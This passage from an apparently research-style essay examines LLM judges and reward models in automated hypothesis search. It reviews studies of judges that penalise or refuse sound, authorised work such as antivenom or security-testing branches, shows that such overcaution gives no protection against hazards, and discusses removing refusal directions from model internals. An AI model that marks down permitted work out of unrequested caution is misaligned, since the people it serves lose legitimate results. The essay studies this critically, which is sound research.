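| Alter the toxin to find where antibodies bind | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Make the toxin more stable for study | 8 | 7 | excluded | 1 | excluded |

With the gate, the log records that the system excluded the fourth hypothesis for safety, and a toxicologist could challenge the decision. With the combined score, the third hypothesis gets 5, the same as a mediocre idea with no risk, so the developer can't tell the two apart unless the judge reports Q and R separately.

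A gate also makes errors easier to define. Once an idea has passed, its risk shouldn't count against it again, so any remaining penalty for risk is a mistake that researchers can measure. With a combined score, they would first have to agree on the right value of λ, and a low score for the third hypothesis might be what the designers wanted.

The combined score handles close decisions better than a gate does. If two hypotheses are almost equally good, most scientists would rather start with the safer one, but a gate treats a risk of 4 the same as a risk of 0. A gate also rejects an outstanding idea that is just over the limit, which could survive under a combined score with a small λ. A gate that checks ideas one at a time can also miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. Co-Scientist partly deals with this by treating each combination the Evolution agent writes as a new hypothesis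 and reviewing it.

In the last column, the gate works as intended, but the search still ranks the second hypothesis above the better third one. The safety log would not show this. The same could happen behind a provider's classifiers, since they don't change how the judge scores what they let through.

Co-Scientist's debates give somewhat more information than a bare score, because the Ranking agent has to explain each choice. A developer could search the explanations for remarks about risk. But the agent might call the third hypothesis impractical rather than risky, and that criticism could be fair, since work with toxins often requires special facilities and permits.

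## Is it the judge's trained values that do the selecting?

If a judge penalizes sensitive hypotheses, the cause could be safety training that taught it to avoid harm, or simply a lack of knowledge about toxins. Two studies from 2026 bear on the cause, although neither involves a search. One tested how firmly judges keep to their own standard of what is safe, and the other tested how much a reward model retains the preferences of its underlying language model.

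### New facts and new rules

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 judges decide whether users' requests were safe. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were specialised safety classifiers. The study divides each verdict into two steps. The judge works out which sensitive category a request x belongs to, if any, and how severe it is. It then applies the developer's policy s to that reading:

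$$f(x \mid s) = g(h(x),\, s)$$

Here h is the judge's understanding of the request and g is its application of the policy. A neutral remark about the history of discrimination against women falls in the violence and hate category but has low severity, so the study's standard policy counts it as safe. A judge could get this wrong by misreading the remark, or by reading it correctly and applying a stricter rule of its own.

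The researchers tested the steps separately by changing one input at a time and measuring the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed. They explained an unfamiliar term to test the judge's understanding, and changed the policy to test whether the judge applied it. Because a flip can be a mistake, they also compared the verdicts with human labels.

Judges could use new facts. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which were probably absent from many of the judges' training data, a short explanation raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge flags with the share of flagged requests that are unsafe.) F1 rose by 0.09 for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, but fell slightly for Qwen3. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. Explaining regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts did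 not consistently improve results, probably because most of the judges had already learned the terms in training.

New rules had much less effect. When the researchers removed the safety policy from the instructions, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.02, so the judges evidently already applied a similar policy. The researchers then tried two altered policies. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a sensitive category as unsafe, even a request for support resources. On the multilingual prompts, following these policies would have required changing more than 15% of verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

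A developer who told one of these judges that working exploits were acceptable might therefore see little change in its scores. The effect would depend on the judge, since GPT-5.2 was consistently among the easiest to steer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the hardest. Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy, so a developer couldn't identify a flexible judge from its benchmark results.

An earlier study found judges much more responsive. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small judges assess records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and a lenient one. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 398 changes, 397 were from unsafe to safe, as expected. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, changed 59% of its verdicts, all in the same direction.

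The two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how much risk they allowed, which may be easier for a judge to follow than a policy that reverses its treatment of a whole subject. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the altered policies in the study by Alloula and colleagues also differed only in being stricter, and judges followed it poorly. Weng and colleagues also chose many borderline cases, where a small change in strictness can reverse the verdict. An instruction to be lenient may therefore help a branch the judge rates as borderline but do little for one it rates as clearly unsafe.

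### Safety labels and neutral labels

The judges might have failed to follow the altered policies because they didn't understand them. To check, Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed every reference to safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies. The researchers conclude that the judges understood the policies, but that their own safety boundary was hard to shift when the task was about safety.

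Accuracy improved less consistently. Neutral labels raised it in eight of the ten comparisons under altered policies, once from 57.5% to 68.1%. In one of the other two, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about as good as guessing. The judges changed their verdicts more readily with neutral labels, but didn't always change the right ones.

When the researchers changed the labels, they also simplified the instructions. Under the original instructions, the judge had to find a category, determine its severity, and then decide whether that severity was unsafe. The neutral version stated which content belonged in class 1 and which in class 2. These simpler instructions could have caused some of the extra flips. The two versions gave similar accuracy under the standard policy, but the judges did just as well with no policy, so the similarity is weak evidence about which instructions were easier to follow.

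Another test used a rule unrelated to real safety, under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it correctly to conversations about sport and other harmless topics more than 95% of the time. The researchers then had the judges apply the same rule to the multilingual prompts, all of which should have counted as safe because none mentions a ball sport. Most judges again did as instructed, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of the prompts wrong.

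Of these tests, this one comes closest to a search judge that is supposed to rate one thing but reacts to another. If a judge looking only for ball sports still flags self-harm, a judge rating only correctness might mark down an exploit. The comparison isn't exact, because the sports instructions still asked whether the request was "unsafe", which could easily bring back the word's usual meaning. A search judge asked for a mark out of ten isn't given that word. The results with neutral labels suggest that its safety boundary might therefore have less influence, but nobody appears to have tested this with quality scores.

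### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. They compared how the reward models ranked possible answers to 54 versions of a question that asked for the greatest or worst thing in the world in one word. The answers came from a psychological dictionary of words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion, such as "love" and "family".

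The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to what is greatest than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The gap between the two groups' averages was 0.40 to 0.43 times the typical spread (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed a normal distribution, the average for one group would be above about two-thirds of the other group's results. The Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included an average of five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

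These ten models differed in more than their base model. To isolate its effect, the researchers trained new reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of responses, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In other runs, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference. Even then, reward models trained on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two. Reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its preferences too.

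These results are about agency and communion, not refusal, and they come from one-word answers. They still make it more plausible that a reward model built on a safety-trained chat model would inherit some of the chat model's caution. But preference data often includes examples of good and bad refusals, which could weaken or strengthen that caution.

Some of a judge's preferences may predate its safety training. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original pretrained models' word probabilities, before developers had trained the models to follow instructions or refuse anything. A judge could similarly have learned to associate exploits with crime from ordinary web pages. To test this, researchers could build one reward model on the pretrained version of a language model and another on its safety-trained version, using the same preference data, and have both score the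 same sensitive branches.

### Four explanations for one low score

Suppose security specialists would give the login-page program 8 out of 10, but the system records a 5. The difference has at least four possible causes.

- **A trained concern about harm.** The judge considers what damage the program could do, overestimates it, and lowers the score.
- **A learned association.** The program resembles text that the judge learned to treat as bad, and the score falls whether or not the program is dangerous.
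- **An outside classifier.** A filter blocked the call, and the 5 came from a substitute model or from the program's rule for missing scores.
- **Ordinary misjudgement.** The judge didn't recognise that running the program would settle the question.

A single score can't distinguish between these, but changing one thing at a time could. The table shows what should happen to the 3-point penalty in each case.

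| Change | Concern about harm | Learned association | Outside classifier | Misjudged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same model without safety training | shrinks | shrinks, unless it came from pretraining | stays | stays |
| Describe the program in less alarming words | mostly stays | shrinks | may disappear | stays |
| Make the program less dangerous but keep the wording | shrinks | stays | mostly stays | stays |
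| Remove the provider's filter | stays | stays | disappears | stays |
| Explain why the program would settle the question | stays | stays | stays | shrinks |

Real results would be less tidy because several causes can act at once. Removing safety training can also change a model's general ability as a judge, so the comparison needs ordinary branches as controls. If the model without safety training also scored the branch about slow page loading differently, safety training might not be why its score for the exploit changed.

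### Evidence for each explanation

An outside classifier is the easiest cause to confirm, since the API usually records the block. These filters probably explain most of the Claude refusals in *RefusalBench* and most of GPT-5.5's on routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They can also affect judges that rate safety. Alloula and colleagues had to exclude Claude Sonnet 4.5 from one dataset because more than 10% of the items lacked a usable verdict, partly due to content filtering.

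There is good evidence that a learned association drives refusals when models answer requests. In the cyber-defence competition, a request's general meaning predicted refusals far better than attack words did, and agents in *BioSecBench-Refusal* generally refused routine tasks more often than disguised hazardous ones. When models score answers, the best evidence is that judges rated the same answer as safer after an apology was added. None of these results shows how many points a judge would take off a sound exploit.

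Some evidence suggests that judges respond to more than wording. Pasch's judges were lenient mainly towards ethical refusals, not technical ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. Six judges rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating someone's credit score. Claude Haiku 4.5 was unusual in marking most of the answers unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Yet it had rated 73% of the requests themselves as safe, so the subject alone doesn't explain its ratings of the answers.

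Haiku's verdicts were also fairly stable when the researchers reworded the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.65 between its verdicts on different versions of the same answer. Alpha across the six judges was −0.04, compared with 0.60 for answers to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. Haiku therefore seems to have applied a consistent rule that the other judges didn't. The rule may have been a good one, because GPT-4o mini often gave a bare verdict without any warning, and the study had no expert labels to show which judges were right.

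Plenty of evidence also points to ordinary misjudgement. The judges that looked for omissions in medical answers did little better than chance. Random-looking instability can also resemble caution. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to a policy, such as a version number or notes about a review committee, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Moving a policy's exceptions to the beginning, without altering their content, changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's normal variation. A developer who measured overcaution with only one version of the instructions could mistake such an effect for a settled preference.

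The evidence supports each explanation in some setting, but no study has determined which one applied when a judge marked down a sound branch. For prompted judges, concern and association are the hardest to tell apart, because safety training can produce both and both can lead to the same score.

### Looking inside the judge

Researchers can sometimes look for the cause of a model's behavior in its internal activity instead of inferring it from the output. Earlier work found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction, a pattern of activity that can be removed while leaving the rest of the model in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what triggers that pattern in four open models.

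In OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, the refusal pattern developed mostly after pretraining. The pretrained model had only a weak early form of it, but its representation of moral content was already almost fully formed. Removing the pattern cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and barely changed the model's score on moral judgements, from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal pattern lowered the moral-judgement score from 0.75 to 0.60, a much larger drop than removing random patterns caused.

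Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the models' internal activity between 42 pairs of matched requests to see which affected refusal. In OLMo-3, swapping the moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, about what a single harm signal could account for. Refusal in that model therefore looks more like a reaction to a harm cue than a result of its wider moral judgement, though the gap between the two figures is uncertain with so few pairs. In a similar test on Llama, the figures were nearly equal, at 79% and 85%, so its refusals seem to draw on broader moral content. "Trained values" may therefore be a fair description of what drives refusal in some models but not in others.

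The same technique could test a judge. Researchers could have OLMo-3 score pairs of equally good branches, one sensitive and one ordinary, then remove its refusal pattern and have it score them again. If only the sensitive branches gained points, refusal training was probably lowering their scores. With Llama, a change would be harder to interpret because the removal also damages its other judgements.

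A negative result would not rule out an influence from safety training, because a judge can recognise harm without activating the pattern that produces a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found that the harm signal was strongest in the middle of the network, while the refusal pattern grew towards the end and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A judge that outputs a number might therefore use only the harm signal. Researchers would have to remove the harm signal and the refusal pattern one at a time.

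For reward models, there is a more direct method. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a sum of contributions from features that people can interpret:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here z_i is how strongly a response activates feature i, and w_i is that feature's learned weight. A feature for harmful actions and advice lowers the score. Changing the weights of safety features shifted the scores of the targeted responses and hardly affected others. With such a model, a developer could see how many points the harm feature took off the login-page program's score and whether removing that feature changed the ranking.

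That would rule out poor knowledge as the reason for those lost points, but the feature might respond to real danger or just to text that looks dangerous. To find out, the developer could compare the feature's activity on a program that tests the company's own page and on a similar program aimed at a stranger's page. A language model named the features based on examples of what activates them, so a label like "harmful actions" is only approximate.

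There is good evidence that safety data can shape a reward model's scores. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the labels on a small, carefully chosen share of safety examples before training. The resulting models did much worse at scoring safety but about as well at scoring ordinary chat. However, the experiment measured whether the models made the right choices on a safety benchmark, not whether they penalized legitimate work.

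### From over-refusal to influence

Suppose the tests have ruled out filters and poor knowledge, and a judge scores the login-page program lower with safety training than without it. If the search drops the program because of that lower score, safety training has changed what the search returns. This is true whether the judge lowered the score because of possible harm or because the text was familiar, as long as it learned that reaction in safety training.

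Wrongly rejected branches are particularly useful evidence that the judge's trained values affect selection. The judge may drop a branch that attacks a stranger's website because its instructions require it, or because the branch doesn't answer the company's question. Neither reason applies to a branch that is sound, authorised and harmless. If the judge consistently scores such branches lower than equally good ones on ordinary subjects, the penalty is easier to attribute to training.

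A judge's trained values could influence selection even if it never over-refuses. If a judge dropped every dangerous branch and no legitimate ones, its over-refusal rate would be zero, but its values could still strongly affect which branches the search selects. Researchers who studied only its treatment of legitimate work would miss this effect.

### Influence without protection

A judge strict enough to reject routine work can still let dangerous branches through, as the agents in *BioSecBench-Refusal* showed, so overcaution is not a reliable safety measure.

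Let h be the share of branches that are hazardous, d_H the share of hazardous branches the judge drops, and d_R the share of routine branches it drops. Among the branches that remain, the hazardous share is

$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{h(1-d_H)}{h(1-d_H) + (1-h)(1-d_R)}$$

This is lower than h only if d_H is greater than d_R, no matter how much the judge drops overall. The table applies the formula to 100 branches, 10 of them hazardous, with invented rates for four judges.

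| Judge | Routine dropped | Hazardous dropped | Branches left | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops nothing for safety | 0% | 0% | 100 | 10% |
| Drops both kinds alike | 40% | 40% | 60 | 10% |
| Drops routine work more often | 40% | 20% | 62 | 13% |
| Tells them apart well | 10% | 80% | 83 | 2% |

The judge that drops hazardous and routine branches at the same rate removes 40 branches, which reduces the hazardous ones from 10 to 6 but leaves their proportion unchanged. The reduction would help if the search continued with every remaining branch, but a beam search keeps a fixed number. If it kept 20 of them, chosen without regard to danger, about two would be hazardous, the same as with the judge that drops nothing. With the judge that drops routine branches more often, between two and three would be hazardous, even though safety training had strongly affected the selection.

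Measuring protection therefore requires both hazardous and routine branches. Even then, a failure to stop hazards can have different causes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies harmful requests hidden in encoded text, notes that a refusal rate can't show whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to act. Better safety data might fix the first problem, while the second would need a change in how the model uses the harm it already recognises. When a judge gives a hazardous branch a high score, the score likewise can't show which of these failures occurred.

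### Whether a badly aimed value is still a value

One could reply that a value can be real even if the judge applies it badly. A customs officer who confiscates every chemistry set because some chemicals explode may sincerely care about public safety. Similarly, a judge that marks down antivenom research along with toxin production might be acting on a real concern about harm but failing to tell the two apart. On this view, over-refusal is evidence of trained values, and the missed hazards show only that the judge needs better information.

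Some of the findings fit this reply quite well. The judges in the study by Alloula and colleagues changed their verdicts when given the meaning of an unfamiliar term, but mostly kept them when told to apply a different standard. A person with a firm view about harm might do the same. They might also willingly sort requests into groups 1 and 2 by a rule they disagreed with, since this wouldn't commit them to calling anything safe.

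But the reply only helps if the judge's scores respond to harm. If the customs officer still confiscated a set after learning that it contained only salt and food colouring, concern for safety would no longer be a good explanation. A judge can be tested the same way, by changing the facts about danger and keeping the rest of the branch the same. If its score for the toxin experiment rises when the plan uses an inactivated toxin, that supports concern about harm as the explanation. If the score doesn't move even though the judge clearly recognised the change, an association with the word "toxin" explains the result just as well. The evidence so far is mixed. Stated motives changed the scores of most reward models in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but stated authorisation didn't help in the cyber-defence competition.

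Even a judge that passed this test might not make a search safer. Calling its penalty a value helps explain where the penalty comes from, but the hazardous share in the table depends only on which branches the judge drops. A sincere but badly informed judge could have the same rates as one that reacts to alarming words, and the search would then let through just as many hazards. However, better information about the branches might correct the sincere judge, while the other would probably need retraining or replacement.
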